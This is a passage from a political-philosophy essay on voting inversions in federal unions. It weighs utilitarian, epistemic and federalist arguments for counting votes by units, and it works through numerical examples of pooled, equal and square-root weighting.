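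Suppose that the units of 100, 10 and 10 are each unanimous on every question and equally likely to be for or against. Under a pooled vote the large unit always wins, so its members always get their way and everyone else gets their way half the time. That satisfies 110 people on average. If the units count equally, each is on the winning side three quarters of the time, so everyone does equally well, but only 90 people are satisfied on average. A concern for how welfare is distributed can therefore favour equal units over the pooled majority, but it has to be strong enough to justify satisfying 20 fewer people per decision on average. The units also have to be far more united than a place that splits 60 to 40.

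The utilitarian results show how best to combine the units' votes when nobody will count the votes inside them, so they don't challenge the pooled majority. Barberà and Jackson observe that a union with only one district is in effect a direct democracy, and that this is the most efficient case. The same is true if every person is a district. In between, some welfare is usually lost. In *Welfarist evaluations of decision rules under interstate utility dependencies*, Beisbart and Hartmann (2010) trace this loss to the information that the units' verdicts leave out. The same missing information makes some inversions unavoidable. The exception is a union in which each unit is perfectly united, because a unit's verdict then contains all the information about its members' preferences.

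There may be good reasons to accept the loss. Frequent referendums are expensive, and most people have no time to study every proposal. Still, whether countries should vote as blocs is a separate question from how much weight each should have if they do.

The formula's weights are also less secure than they appear, because Barberà and Jackson assume that preferences in different countries are independent. When Beisbart and Hartmann drop this assumption, the best rule may be only a list of which combinations of states can pass a proposal, and an extra state's support could even make a proposal fail. In their simulations for the European Union, the earlier results mostly hold, except in cases such as states with partly opposed interests.

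Some ways of protecting a union's small members reduce welfare less than others. Beisbart, Bovens and Hartmann (2005), in *A utilitarian assessment of alternative decision rules in the Council of Ministers*, compared seven rules for a union of 25 countries. When proposals were beneficial on average, requiring support from a majority of countries that together held a majority of the population reduced welfare much less than giving small countries extra votes and raising the threshold. When proposals were harmful on average, this double requirement also prevented most of the harm that a simple majority by population allowed.

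### The chance of being right

In the argument from correctness, a vote is a judgement about which option is better. The most famous version is Condorcet's jury theorem, from the eighteenth century. Suppose one of two options is right, and voters judge independently, each with the same better-than-even chance of picking it. Then the chance that the majority is right approaches certainty as the number of voters grows.

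Three voters who are each right with probability 0.6 have a majority that is right with probability

0.6³ + 3 × 0.6² × 0.4 = 0.648.

With nine such voters it is 0.733. With 10,000 voters who are each right only 51 percent of the time, it is about 0.977.

Grouping the voters reduces this accuracy. If the nine voters form three groups of three, each group is right with probability 0.648, and a majority of the groups is right with probability 0.716. Wodak cites Philip Boland's 1989 proof of the general result.

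Robert Goodin and Kai Spiekermann accept in *An Epistemic Theory of Democracy* (2018) that counting by districts loses some accuracy, but they consider the loss minimal. Wodak reports their example of 1,001 voters who each have a 55% chance of being right. A majority of all the voters is right with a probability of about 99.9%. If the voters are split into 11 equal districts, a majority of districts is right with a probability of about 99.5%. The gap shrinks as districts grow, so Goodin and Spiekermann see virtually no difference for constituencies of the usual size.

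Wodak replies that a small loss is still a loss. He imagines a hospital choosing between two diagnostic tests that nearly always agree. When they disagree, the first is almost certainly right. He concludes that, other things being equal, the hospital should use the first test, however rarely the choice matters. This is correct, but a hospital might reasonably use the second test if it were much cheaper. Beisbart and Bovens suggest two benefits that might make up for the loss in politics. People may take more interest in a vote within a unit they identify with, and a board of representatives may deliberate better than a whole population. But these benefits don't obviously require letting a majority of units override a majority of voters.

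The second spread shows why the pooled majority is the better guide when the two methods disagree. Suppose that each of the 55 voters is right with probability 0.55 and that, before the vote, both options were equally likely to be right. Each vote in a side's lead multiplies the odds that it is right by 0.55/0.45, or about 1.22. Red's three wins by one vote each give odds of about 1.8 to 1 that Red is right. Blue's two wins by 11 votes each give odds of about 83 to 1 that Blue is right. All the votes together favour Blue by about 45 to 1, but a count of districts picks Red.

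Wodak also points out that if the theorem applied to mass elections, large districts would nearly all reach the same verdict and inversions would be very rare, which they are not. This is a problem for anyone who relies on the theorem, including those who use it to defend pooling. The theorem may not apply because voters have different interests, in which case there may be no single right answer to find, or because they get their information from the same few sources and make the same mistakes.

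### When people make the same mistakes

Condorcet's theorem assumes that voters err independently. If a thousand people repeat one newspaper's opinion, their votes provide less evidence than a thousand independent judgements would. Wodak notes that later versions of the theorem allow for some dependence, but strong dependence can change which method is more reliable, pooling all the votes or counting them by group.

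Suppose voters fall into three groups, and everyone in a group follows the same source. The three sources are independent, and each is right with probability 0.6. One group contains most of the voters, so a pooled vote always matches that group's source and is right with probability 0.6. Counting each group once gives the majority of three independent opinions, which is right with probability 0.648, as with Condorcet's three voters. Here unit-first counting is more reliable, and the inversions it produces are more likely to be right than the overall majorities they override.

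Wodak allows for this only in a footnote, where he says that the distribution of votes matters if it correlates with voters' reliability. His point is slightly different, because the voters in this example are all equally reliable and only the number who share a source varies.

The advantage is modest, and fairly small changes to the example remove it. In the last row of the next table, the large group has 55 percent of the voters and the other two have 22.5 percent each. All the groups are big enough that chance variation does not matter.

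| Assumptions | Pooled vote right | Majority of groups right |
|---|---|---|
| Three independent sources, each right 0.6 of the time | 0.6 | 0.648 |
| The two small groups share a source | 0.6 | 0.6 |
| The large group's source is right 0.75 of the time | 0.75 | 0.72 |
| Half of each group ignores its source and judges independently | 0.744 | 0.648 |

If the two small groups share a source, counting groups gives that source two of the three votes. Outvoting the large group can also be a mistake if its source is better than the others. If the small groups' sources are each right 60 percent of the time, pooling everyone's votes is more accurate than counting groups once the large group's source is right more than about 69 percent of the time.

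The last row may be the most realistic, because few people take all their opinions from one place. Suppose that the independent half of each group is also right with probability 0.6. When a group's source is right, 80 percent of the group votes correctly. When the source is wrong, 30 percent still does. Each group's majority therefore follows its source, and counting groups is no more reliable than before. But a pooled vote is now right whenever the large group's source is right, and also when that source is wrong and both of the others are right. Its probability of being right is 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.36, or 0.744. The improvement comes from the large group's dissenters, whose votes don't affect the result under unit-first counting.

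The argument supports counting units once each only if the units match the sources of error, the sources are independent and about equally good, and hardly anyone dissents from their own group. Electoral districts rarely come close to meeting these conditions. Hélène Landemore has argued that large groups judge well because their members think in different ways. Wodak doubts that a win in many districts shows this kind of diversity, since he sees no reason to expect Kansans and Kentuckians to use different methods of predicting the economy, and he thinks the larger side is likely to be more diverse anyway. Nations with separate languages and news media are better candidates. Even there, the argument supports one vote for each independent source, so two nations that watch the same television would share one vote, and a nation with two separate presses would get two.

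The argument also applies only to questions with a right answer. If everyone in each group copies one opinion about whether a dam is safe, a large group's votes provide no more evidence than a small group's, which is a reason to give the groups equal weight. But if everyone in a group wants the dam because they need the electricity, each of them loses something when the vote goes the other way, which is a utilitarian reason to weight groups by population. Many votes in a union involve both kinds of question, and a ballot does not record which one the voter was answering.

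## The standing of constituent communities

In the arguments so far, individuals have been the only parties to a common decision. Federalists say that some communities are parties too. A constituent community is a founding or lasting member of a union and has claims of its own, unlike a district that exists only for counting votes. The federal defence of inversions has four premises.

1. Some communities have standing in the union, as well as the people who live in them.
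2. Standing entitles a community to a part in common decisions, and not only to control of its own affairs.
3. A community speaks through the majority of its members.
4. Its voice may count even against the pooled majority.

If all four premises are true, a pooled majority can lose without being wronged, because other parties also had a claim to decide. But someone can accept some of the premises without accepting that conclusion. A person who accepts only the first can support letting Quebec run its own schools and still want Canadian elections to pool everyone's votes. A person who accepts only the first two can support giving each community a fixed share of the common vote, split in proportion to its members' votes.

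Federal systems usually give citizens of small units more voting weight, or give the units' representatives a veto. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Federalism* (2003), this raises the question of "why member units should matter for the allocation of political power among individuals". Federalists give four main answers, which support quite different voting rules.

### Members' interests

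The philosopher Andreas Føllesdal (2001), in *Federal Inequality Among Equals*, bases a community's standing only on the claims of its individual members. As a contractualist, he judges institutions by principles that everyone affected could accept as free and equal persons. People have an interest in controlling the institutions that shape their lives and in avoiding domination, or subjection to the arbitrary will of others. When people in a region have different interests from the union's majority, they can reasonably want protection from that majority. Føllesdal adds that local people usually know more about local circumstances, and that leaving a decision to them saves everyone else the work of studying it.

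But people in large units have the same interests as people in small ones. In the earlier example of units with 100, 10 and 10 voters, any extra control for the 20 people in the small units means less control for the 100.

A contractualist can reply that although everyone has an equal interest in avoiding domination, members of the small units are in more danger of it. Under a pooled vote, the 100 can outvote the 20 on every question and can never be outvoted by them. This may justify some protection if the small units do lose repeatedly. But equal weights let 12 people in the two small units bind the other 108, which should also worry anyone concerned about domination.

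Føllesdal uses the European Union as his example of unequal weights. When he wrote, Germany had ten votes in the Council for more than 80 million people and Luxembourg had two for 400,000, so each of Luxembourg's votes represented about a fortieth as many people as each of Germany's. He says citizens had not found this disrespectful, presumably because they assumed there were good reasons for it, such as the risk that small countries would always lose. Their assumption doesn't show that the reasons were good. Germany had five times Luxembourg's votes, with 200 times its population. A concern for members' interests leads more naturally to this kind of compromise between equal votes and votes in proportion to population than to one vote per country.

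### Peoples as agents

Perhaps a people is an agent in its own right. It can sign a treaty, owe a debt or suffer a wrong, and the debt remains after everyone who incurred it has died. If a people is an agent, its claim to a say in common decisions need not be the sum of its members' claims.

Versions of this idea are older than modern democracy. French Protestant writers of the sixteenth century treated the people as a corporate body with a right to resist unlawful rulers. Johannes Althusius, whom many regard as the father of modern federalist thought, argued in 1603 that families, guilds, cities and provinces all had political claims. He based those claims on how each association helped make a holy life possible, not on individuals' interest in autonomy.

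Many philosophers would object that only individuals matter in the end. A people has no experiences, and things can go well or badly for it only if they go well or badly for some individual. If a decision makes nearly everyone's life worse, it would be strange to say that the benefit to a people makes up for that.

Peoples can hold claims even if they matter only because of individuals. A company can have a claim against a customer who has not paid, even if companies matter only because of the people who own them, work for them or buy from them. Who holds a claim is a separate question from why anyone should respect it. But if the reasons for respecting a people's claim come from individuals, those reasons also limit the claim. Even if Luxembourg is an agent, that would not settle how many Germans should give way to it.

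Føllesdal discusses a hypothetical contract in which representatives of the joining nations agree on the terms of their federation without knowing which nation each of them represents. He warns that such contracts can be suspected of reifying groups, or treating them as things with interests of their own, unless the argument appeals only to the interests of individuals.

The example of the three units shows why the warning matters. Suppose, as in the welfare calculation, that each unit is unanimous and equally likely to support or oppose any proposal. Under pooling, the large unit then always determines the outcome.

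| What the representative assumes | Chance of getting her way, votes pooled | Chance of getting her way, units equal |
|---|---|---|
| She is equally likely to come from any of the three units | 67% | 75% |
| She is equally likely to be any of the 120 people | 92% | 75% |

If she wants to get her way as often as possible, she chooses equal weights in the first case and pooling in the second. So we can't use the contract to determine whether units or persons are the basic parties, because whoever sets it up has to decide that beforehand.

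### Citizens of both union and unit

A less mysterious answer is that each person belongs to two political communities. In a confederation, the centre typically makes decisions that bind the member governments. In a federation, it also makes laws that bind citizens directly. James Madison described this in *Federalist* 39, one of the essays defending the American constitution. The common government, he wrote, operates "on the individual citizens composing the nation" (quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy). The encyclopedia places Madison in a tradition that allows sovereignty to be divided between the union and the states. A Virginian is then a citizen of both Virginia and the United States, and may claim a part in the union's decisions in both capacities.

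The German philosopher Jürgen Habermas applies a similar idea to Europe. According to a review of his book *The Crisis of the European Union* in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews, he asks how Europeans can come to see themselves as making the laws they live under. His answer involves a "doubled" sovereign, the European citizens and the European peoples (Habermas, 2015). The same individuals belong to both. They have a reason to keep their role as members of separate peoples, because a union that absorbed the member states might lose what those states have achieved. In *Perchè è necessaria e com'è possibile la trasformazione*, Habermas calls for a democratic union that preserves the social and civil achievements of the nation state.

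If both counts cover the same people, though, it is hard to see what the second one adds. The two small units can defeat a proposal that 68 of the 120 voters support, but the pooled count already included the 12 people whose No votes carried those units, and the second count only gives their votes more weight.

The best reply is that one person can have different opinions in her two roles. As a European, a Dane might think the union would run better with a single working language, but as a member of the Danish people, she might want to refuse it. If she votes separately for a European parliament and for the national government that represents her in the Council, she has some chance to express both opinions. A referendum doesn't give her that chance if officials count her one ballot twice, first with everyone else's and then with her unit's. So dual citizenship is a better argument for two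 chambers than for a double count of the same votes.

According to an abstract in *Two articles by Jürgen Habermas* (2012), shared sovereignty calls for more symmetry between the Council, where the states sit, and the Parliament, which the citizens elect. There would be no symmetry if the peoples could overrule the citizens. Habermas's view therefore supports something like a concurrent majority, in which both sides must agree, but not a rule under which the constituent units decide alone.

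### The founding agreement

The remaining answer is that the units joined the federation on certain terms. This applies to what the political scientist Alfred Stepan calls "coming together" federations, in which independent states pool some of their powers for security or prosperity. The United States, Canada, Switzerland and Australia are the usual examples. The founders of such unions typically limit the central government's power so that majorities can't override a member.

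Suppose the units of 100, 10 and 10 are independent countries and the large one proposes a union. Each small country now sets its own tariffs. In a union with pooled votes, 61 people in the large country could set them for everybody. The small countries agree to join only if each country has an equal vote, and the large country accepts. If it later insists on pooling the votes, it breaks a promise that the others relied on when they gave up their independence.

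This argument requires only that someone made a promise and that people relied on it. It doesn't depend on whether peoples are agents, or on whether the small countries would have lost every vote. That makes it simpler than the other three, but it can be challenged on who made the promise, how it was obtained and whether anyone made one at all.

**Later generations.** Nobody alive today agreed to the American constitution. The constitutional lawyer Vicki Jackson observes that parts of a founding compromise may become less justifiable over time, and considers whether this has happened to the United States Senate. Each state has two senators, although the smallest has about 585,000 residents and the largest about 39.29 million, or 67 times as many, and this gap has grown over time. Føllesdal accepts that people who enter a federation have an interest in controlling how fast their institutions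 change, but thinks this interest may carry less weight once the transition is over.

Defenders of small states can reply that if the passage of time releases one side from the bargain, it should release both. Today's Delawareans never agreed to give up their state's independence, just as today's Californians never promised Delaware an equal vote in the Senate. Yet most people who want to end that equal vote don't propose letting Delaware leave. This reply is good for the 13 original states but much weaker for Wyoming, which was a U.S. territory before it became a state and so had no independence to trade.

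A bargain shows what each party could get, which may have little to do with what it deserved. Suppose one of the small countries owns the only harbour in the region and threatens to withhold it unless it gets three votes. The others agree because they need the harbour. They may now have a duty to keep their word, but their agreement is not evidence that the harbour's owners have three times the standing of anyone else.

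A country that refuses to join a pooled vote because it prefers independence takes nothing from its neighbours. But threatening to help their enemies unless they accept its terms is extortion, and a promise made under that pressure may not be binding. So hard bargaining does not always cancel the duty to keep an agreement. Even when the duty remains, though, it is a duty to honour terms that could have been different. Føllesdal sets such bargains aside for this reason. He wants to know whether an arrangement is legitimate, and states' past acceptance of it does not show that it is.

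**Unions with no founding bargain.** Stepan also identifies "holding together" federations, such as India, Belgium and Spain, which began as unitary states and gave power to regions to prevent unrest or secession. No independent states joined on agreed terms, so there is no founding promise to keep.

Brazil's constitution resembles the American one, but its states have a different history. Sérgio Ferrari, in *The Principle of Equality in Diverse States*, a volume edited by Belser, Bächler and colleagues (2021), points out that American states and Swiss cantons existed before their federations, whereas Brazil's states were never independent and never formed a confederation. Brazil's founders still copied the American rule of equal representation in the Senate, which came from a bargain that Brazilians had never made. Every Brazilian state has three senators, or one for every 177,000 people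 in Roraima and one for every 14.5 million in São Paulo.

A defender could say that a region's agreement to stay in a state should count as much as another region's agreement to join one. That seems right where there has been a real settlement. But the region's main bargaining power was often the prospect of unrest or secession, so the worry about threats applies here too. These settlements have also often given particular regions control over matters such as language and culture, while leaving the central government and its majority largely free to act. If that is what the communities bargained for, the agreement entitles them to self-rule and perhaps nothing more.

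### Self-rule and shared rule

The second premise raises the question of why a community with standing would be entitled to more than control of its own affairs and a pooled vote on common decisions.

The definition of federalism does not answer this. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy defines a federal order as a combination of self-rule and shared rule. Self-rule is a community's power over its own affairs, and shared rule is its part in decisions that bind the whole union. But some federations have what the encyclopedia calls separate federalism, in which the units as such take no part in central decisions. Citizens elect representatives directly to both levels of government, and each level deals with its own subjects. The encyclopedia contrasts this with interlocking federalism, in which the units have seats in central institutions or a chamber of their own. Only interlocking federalism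 gives communities the part in common decisions that the second premise claims for them.

Some of the best democratic arguments for federalism also support only self-rule. In *A(nother) democratic case for federalism*, the legal theorist Michael Da Silva (2024) asks who should take part in which decisions. Two popular answers are everyone affected by a decision and everyone subject to it. Da Silva argues that supporters of either answer have reason to give more say to the people a decision affects most. For example, the height of a bridge on the road to the beach matters most to city residents who go there by bus, so voters in a province where most people own cars may not be the best judges of it.

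Smaller electorates provide this extra say. Da Silva compares a group of 1,000 people with one of 100,000. If a matter concerns only the 1,000, letting them decide it gives each of them ten times the power of a voter in the larger group by Penrose's formula, and their votes still count equally within their own group.

Da Silva wants to combine this with joint decisions on common matters. On the views he defends, everybody has "an equal vote on matters clearly impacting them all". He reserves extra voting weight for decisions that affect some people more than others. His democratic case for federalism therefore more or less accepts the first premise but gives no general support to the second.

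A federalist might answer that self-rule is not secure if a pooled majority can take it away. Da Silva himself makes this point about Scotland. The parliament in London can override or withdraw the Scottish parliament's powers, and he compares Scotland to a child whose parents let her spend her allowance as she likes but can change their minds. If a pooled majority could amend a federal constitution, every unit would be in the same position. The 100 could decide by themselves that the small units' schools were now a common matter.

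This is a strong reason to give units a part in decisions that change the division of powers. An independent court can also protect that division, but many scholars think such courts tend to favour the centre. The argument applies to constitutional amendments, and perhaps to the appointment of the judges who interpret the constitution. It has little bearing on the annual budget or the choice of a president, so long as neither the legislature nor the president can change the division of powers.

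Another answer is that some matters have to be decided jointly but affect communities very differently. A currency union, for example, can't have a separate interest rate for each member. Da Silva's example is a fishing quota in Maine, which affects Maine's fishers directly, people who fish in Massachusetts and Nova Scotia somewhat less, and diners in California a little. If the union has to set the quota, Maine has a good claim to more influence than its population alone would give it. But fixed weights have the same fault here as in the dam case. Equal weight for every state would give landlocked Wyoming at least as much extra influence over the quota as Maine, because Wyoming has fewer people.

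A third answer, from Føllesdal, is that people who enter a union want some control over how their institutions change, and can often get it by taking part in central decisions instead of holding separate powers. A small country that has always made its own commercial law may accept shared rules if it helps write them. This supports the second premise, but mainly during a transition. It also supports giving communities a say in decisions, without establishing how large that say should be. A population-weighted vote, a reserved seat on the drafting committee or a power to delay a law might be enough.

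Units that would otherwise lose every common vote have a further argument, possibly the strongest, but it depends on whether they really are persistent minorities. If they are not, the second premise is convincing for changes to the terms of the union but doubtful for most of what the union does.

### The dissenter inside a unit

The third premise is that a community's view is that of its internal majority. This has an odd effect on people who are outvoted within their own community.

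Suppose a union has two units, and each casts a single block vote weighted by its population. Unit A has 11 people, who all vote Yes. Unit B has 15, of whom eight vote No and seven vote Yes. No wins by 15 to 11, although 18 of the 26 voters want Yes. If the seven Yes voters in B left the union, B's weight would fall to eight and Yes would win by 11 to eight. The seven therefore defeated the proposal they supported by living in B. Voting differently would not have helped them, because B's weight depends on how many people live there, not on how they vote.

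Many American voters are in this position. A Republican in California counts toward the population that gives the state its large share of the Electoral College, but the state's electors regularly vote for the Democrat.

With equal weights, by contrast, a unit of 10 still casts its one vote for No if its four Yes voters leave, so their presence helps neither side.

Every majority decision binds the people who voted against it, as defenders of unit-first counting can point out. But under a pooled count, dissenters lose because more people disagreed with them, and their votes count for their own side until the end. The seven in B lose even though more people agreed with them than disagreed, and the count uses their numbers to support the opposite result.

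A better defence appeals to membership. A Norwegian who disagrees with her government about a treaty can still accept that it speaks for Norway, and so in a sense for her, because she took part in choosing the government and Norway will undertake the treaty as a body. This argument works when a union asks its members whether they will take on a new obligation, but it is less convincing when the union is choosing a president who will govern her directly, because the union can then ask Norwegians individually and doesn't need a collective answer from Norway.

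The defence is weakest for people who regularly disagree with their local majority. Føllesdal says that local autonomy is hard to justify to people whose interests differ systematically from that majority's and who would do better under the majority of the whole union. The larger union may be their best protection, but they lose that protection in common decisions too if the local majority alone determines their unit's position. Some units are not even internally democratic, so their positions may not represent a majority of their people.

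A community can also take part in a decision without casting all its votes the same way. If a unit has ten delegates and its people favour No by 60 to 40, it can send six to vote No and four to vote Yes. The community keeps its full weight, with its dissenters represented in proportion to their numbers. The federal defence therefore needs a reason for giving all ten votes to the community's majority, besides its reasons for giving the community ten delegates.

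### Equal weight and lost margins

The two departures from pooling, giving voters unequal weight and ignoring margins, need separate justifications. Any case for giving the parties equal weight has to rest on the first two premises, which concern the parties and how much say they have. Only the third premise can justify ignoring margins. The fourth can't justify either departure, because it allows the communities' verdict to prevail but doesn't specify how to reach that verdict.

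The inversion in the units of 100, 10 and 10 remains when the count restores the margins, so it does not depend on the third premise. Restoring the margins removes the inversion in Wodak's five equal districts, which therefore depends entirely on that premise.

The four grounds of standing also differ in what they justify.

| Ground of standing | Equal weight for each unit? | Ignoring margins inside units? |
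|---|---|---|
| Members' interests | Rarely, though small units may need some extra weight against domination | No, because outvoted members have the same interests |
| Peoples as agents | Yes, as with parties to a contract | Yes, because an agent either agrees or does not |
| Citizens of both union and unit | Perhaps, in a count alongside a pooled one | Only where each people must give a single answer |
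| Founding agreement | Yes, if those were the terms | Yes, if those were the terms |

Giving very unequal units equal weight is a choice that needs as much justification as any other. In the volume edited by Belser and colleagues, the constitutional lawyer Anna Gamper observes that scholars have traditionally asked for a justification when a federation treats its units differently, but have accepted identical treatment despite large differences between them.

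A defender of the American founding agreement can use it to support equal weight for states in the Senate, but not the winner-take-all rule that most states use in presidential elections. The Constitution gives every state two senators, who vote as individuals and often on opposite sides, so the agreement gave states equal weight without requiring each to speak with one voice. In the Electoral College, large states have many more electors than small ones, but nearly every state gives all its electors to the candidate who wins there, so the size of the winner's margin in most states doesn't count. The Constitution doesn't require this. It lets each state legislature decide how to appoint the electors, and Maine and Nebraska divide theirs.

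Only the view of peoples as agents justifies both departures without relying on a particular agreement, but it also naturally leads to a veto for each people, which most federalists would not welcome. If a union needs a people's consent, it does not have that consent when two other peoples outvote it. Confederations often grant such vetoes, and theorists of the European Union still disagree about whether every member state should have one over all decisions. Madison and Alexander Hamilton rejected them for the United States because they expected "tedious delays" and constant intrigue. They may have been right, but a majority of units can override a people just as a majority of voters can. Someone who prefers majorities of units to majorities of voters needs to argue that the units are equals in a common decision, which is different from arguing that each must consent.

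The fourth premise also becomes harder to defend as the union's laws reach individuals directly. If a confederation's decision binds only the member governments, it makes sense to count governments, since they will have to act. A federation, however, can tax or imprison the 68 people who voted Yes. Madison observed that the common government acts on individual citizens. This helps to explain why a federation is more than a treaty, but it also gives those citizens a claim on the decision that their communities can't simply exercise for them. A concurrent majority partly respects that claim, but a rule under which the units decide alone does not.

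## Which communities count, and with what weight

Even if some communities have standing in a union, a voting rule still needs a list of them and a weight for each. Wodak argues that any choice of communities will be arbitrary, because voters belong to several at once and nothing picks out the right ones. He also argues that any choice of weights will be perverse, because communities differ in size and every way of weighting them breaks a basic democratic principle.

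### Districts inside districts

An American lives in a state, a congressional district, a county and perhaps a city, and each has its own elections. Wodak imagines a jurisdiction with three equal districts, Q, R and S, each divided into three equal subdistricts. He doesn't give vote totals, but these would fit his description.

| | Q1 | Q2 | Q3 | R1 | R2 | R3 | S1 | S2 | S3 | All votes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
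| Blue | 6 | 6 | 0 | 6 | 6 | 0 | 11 | 11 | 5 | 51 |
| Red | 5 | 5 | 11 | 5 | 5 | 11 | 0 | 0 | 6 | 48 |

Blue wins six of the nine subdistricts, but Red wins two of the three districts, Q and R, each by 21 votes to 12. Someone who thinks a majority of units should decide therefore has to specify whether the units are districts or subdistricts.

The 2012 American presidential election raised the same problem. Barack Obama won the national vote and the Electoral College, but Mitt Romney carried more congressional districts. Counting by district has some precedent, since Maine and Nebraska already award some of their electors that way. Anyone who accepts that states can choose a president against the wishes of most voters therefore needs to explain why congressional districts should not be able to do the same.

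The law can settle which communities count before anyone votes, which makes the result predictable. But a law could name counties as easily as states, and that wouldn't show which choice was better. Wodak adds that the law is sometimes indeterminate too. Treating all levels as equally legitimate doesn't help either. He says majority rule would then have been just as compatible with tossing a coin between Obama and Romney after the votes were in. He admits he can't prove the problem insoluble and leaves his opponents to solve it.

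### Self-governing communities

Federalists have a good answer to the example of 2012. Ohio has a constitution, a legislature and courts, and its people have governed themselves through them for more than two centuries. A congressional district in Ohio has none of these. It elects one member of Congress, and its boundaries usually change after each census. It was not a party to any founding agreement, and it has no citizens of its own. Federalists can therefore give states a say in choosing the president without giving any weight to Romney's lead in congressional districts.

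Wodak's argument doesn't really apply to this federalist position. He says that a defence of electoral majorities *in general* has to work at every level, but a federalist defends only the majorities of certain communities. This distinction also separates some inversions from others. Denmark had inversions in 1971 and 1990. One happened because Greenland and the Faroe Islands, which have their own governments, were over-represented in parliament, and the other because of the thresholds in the party-list system. Wodak grants that a federalist may judge the two differently.

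But this answer needs a clear set of self-governing communities, and many unions don't have one.

**Units drawn for convenience.** Some communities began as lines on an administrator's map. In 1889 Congress split the Dakota Territory and admitted it as two states, which gave its people four senators instead of two. North and South Dakota have governed themselves ever since, and it would be odd to deny that they are communities now because of how they started. However, if Congress had admitted a single Dakota, that would be a community too, with half as many senators. The District of Columbia has an elected mayor and council and more people than Vermont, but it has no senators, because Congress has not made it a state. A federalist who relies on self-government can't just accept the existing list of states, since the list partly reflects what earlier majorities in Congress wanted. (Parties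 also draw boundaries for their own advantage, which is a separate problem.)

**Communities inside communities.** Suppose the large unit in the example with 100, 10 and 10 voters consists of ten provinces of 10 voters, each favouring the proposal by 6 to 4. If the large unit counts as one community, No wins by two units to one. If its provinces count separately, Yes wins by ten to two. The provinces may also have their own legislatures, so we can't choose between the counts by asking which communities govern themselves.

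This is a practical problem in Canada. Many Quebecers believe that Quebec is a people with a right to decide its own future, whatever other Canadians want. In 1995, shortly before Quebec's referendum on independence, the Cree of northern Quebec held their own, and about 96 percent of those who voted wanted to stay in Canada. The reasons for counting Quebec separately from Canada also seem to be reasons for counting the Cree separately from Quebec. A defender of small communities would have trouble arguing that the two cases differ because Quebec is large enough to be a state and the Cree nation is not.

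In Belgium, two sets of self-governing communities overlap. Three regions (Flanders, Wallonia and Brussels) control matters such as transport, and three language communities (Dutch, French and German) control matters such as schools. If Flanders voted No in a national vote while Wallonia and Brussels voted Yes, Yes would win by two regions to one. If the count went by language community instead, and Dutch speakers voted No and French speakers Yes, the result would depend on the German speakers, who number about 80,000 in a country of nearly 12 million.

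A federalist can solve part of this problem by choosing units that fit the question. The language communities should have a say as communities on a proposal to take away their control of schools, and the regions should have one on a proposal to take away their control of transport. This is the sort of non-arbitrary answer Wodak asks for. But it works only for decisions about the communities' own powers. Choosing a president or passing a budget doesn't single out one set of communities.

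Wodak, citing the political theorists Nadia Urbinati and Mark Warren, notes that many interests and identities have no territory. Europe's Roma, for example, are a minority in every country they live in, so counting by country splits their votes among units where other people are the majority. If only self-governing communities can have standing, the Roma have none because they have no government to protect them. That seems backwards if the point of standing is to protect people from domination.

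A state can count people by community without dividing them by territory alone. In New Zealand, voters of Māori descent can choose to vote in a Māori electorate or a general one, and the two kinds cover the same territory. But such a system needs rules for who is eligible and for people who belong to two communities or to none. Territorial units mostly avoid these questions because nearly everyone has one main home. That makes elections easier to run, but it doesn't show that a region has a better claim than a scattered people.

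### Equal weight or weight by population

The next problem is how much each unit should count. Wodak presents this as a dilemma, because weighting units equally violates "one person, one vote" and weighting them by population violates monotonicity, the condition that extra support for a winning option never makes it lose.

His example of equal weights merges districts A, B and C from the first section. Red then wins two districts to one with 18 of the 55 votes. The 33 people in the merged district together have the same say as the 11 people in each of the other two.

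Democracies tolerate some departures from one person, one vote. In *Power Inversion Democracy*, Guerrero lists three familiar ones: the United States Senate, constitutional limits on majorities, and the use of elected representatives. He says the Senate is usually justified on the grounds that distinct political communities need their perspectives reflected equally to preserve their local autonomy. This is a reason for equal weight when a bill threatens a small state's autonomy, but most bills don't threaten it.

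Even electoral districts rarely have equal populations, so requiring units of equal size is less simple than it might seem. Each American state has at least one seat in the House of Representatives, and districts can't cross state lines, so Delaware's only district has nearly as many people as Montana's two combined. (Wodak makes this comparison but gives the abbreviation for Missouri, whose districts are much larger.) For communities, equal size isn't even a sensible aim. A commission can move a district's boundary to add 50,000 people, but nobody could make Luxembourg the size of Germany without turning it into a different community.

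The alternative is to give larger units more weight. To show what goes wrong, Wodak returns to the second spread of the 55 voters, which Red wins by a weight of 33 to 22. Suppose ten new Red voters move into A and ten into B.

| | A | B | C | D | E | All votes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blue | 11 | 11 | 5 | 5 | 5 | 37 |
| Red | 10 | 10 | 6 | 6 | 6 | 38 |
| Weight by population | 21 | 21 | 11 | 11 | 11 | 75 |

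Blue still carries A and B, which now have a combined weight of 42 against 33 for the other three districts, so Blue wins. Red loses with more than half of the votes, although it won earlier with a third. The newcomers, who supported Red, caused this loss by adding weight to A and B without winning either district. Under equal weights, Red would still have won by three districts to two.

Wodak quotes the political scientist William Riker, who called violations of monotonicity "the worst possible sin an electoral system can commit". That may be too strong, since runoff elections can also violate monotonicity, and few people think French presidential elections are illegitimate for that reason. But runoffs violate it only when there are three or more candidates, whereas weighting communities by population can violate it even in a choice between two.

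Nobody in the example changed sides. If some Blue voters had switched to Red, the weights would have stayed the same and Red could only have gained. How often the condition fails depends on what counts as population. When weights come from a census, new residents affect them only after the next one, and staying home on election day doesn't affect them. When weights depend on the number of votes cast, people can help their side by not voting. This violates a related condition, participation, which Wodak also discusses in *The Perversity of Weighted Voting* (2024).

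The Electoral College allocates electors by census, so the problem can still arise there, but more slowly. George W. Bush won Montana by more than 100,000 votes in 2000. Wodak points out that a large migration of Democrats to the state could have helped Bush by increasing its number of electors without changing who won it.

The reply that a state acts as a body is no more convincing for these newcomers than for other dissenters in a presidential election. Weighting by population is also awkward for someone who believes communities have equal standing, because it makes them unequal. It doesn't make individuals equal either, since it ignores margins of victory.

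### Intermediate weights

Many unions use weights between equal votes for each member and votes in proportion to population. When the European Community began, France, West Germany and Italy had four votes each in the Council of Ministers, Belgium and the Netherlands had two each, and Luxembourg had one. The best-known formula of this kind weights each unit in proportion to the square root of its population. Penrose suggested it in 1946, when governments were designing the United Nations, as a way to give everyone the same *a priori* voting power.

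The next table applies these weights to three of the examples.

| Weights | Merged districts (33, 11, 11) | Red newcomers (21, 21, 11, 11, 11) | Unequal units (100, 10, 10) |
|---|---|---|---|
| All votes pooled | Blue, 37–18 | Red, 38–37 | Yes, 68–52 |
| Units equal | Red, 2–1 | Red, 3–2 | No, 2–1 |
| Square root of size | Red, 6.6–5.7 | Red, 9.95–9.17 | Yes, 10–6.3 |
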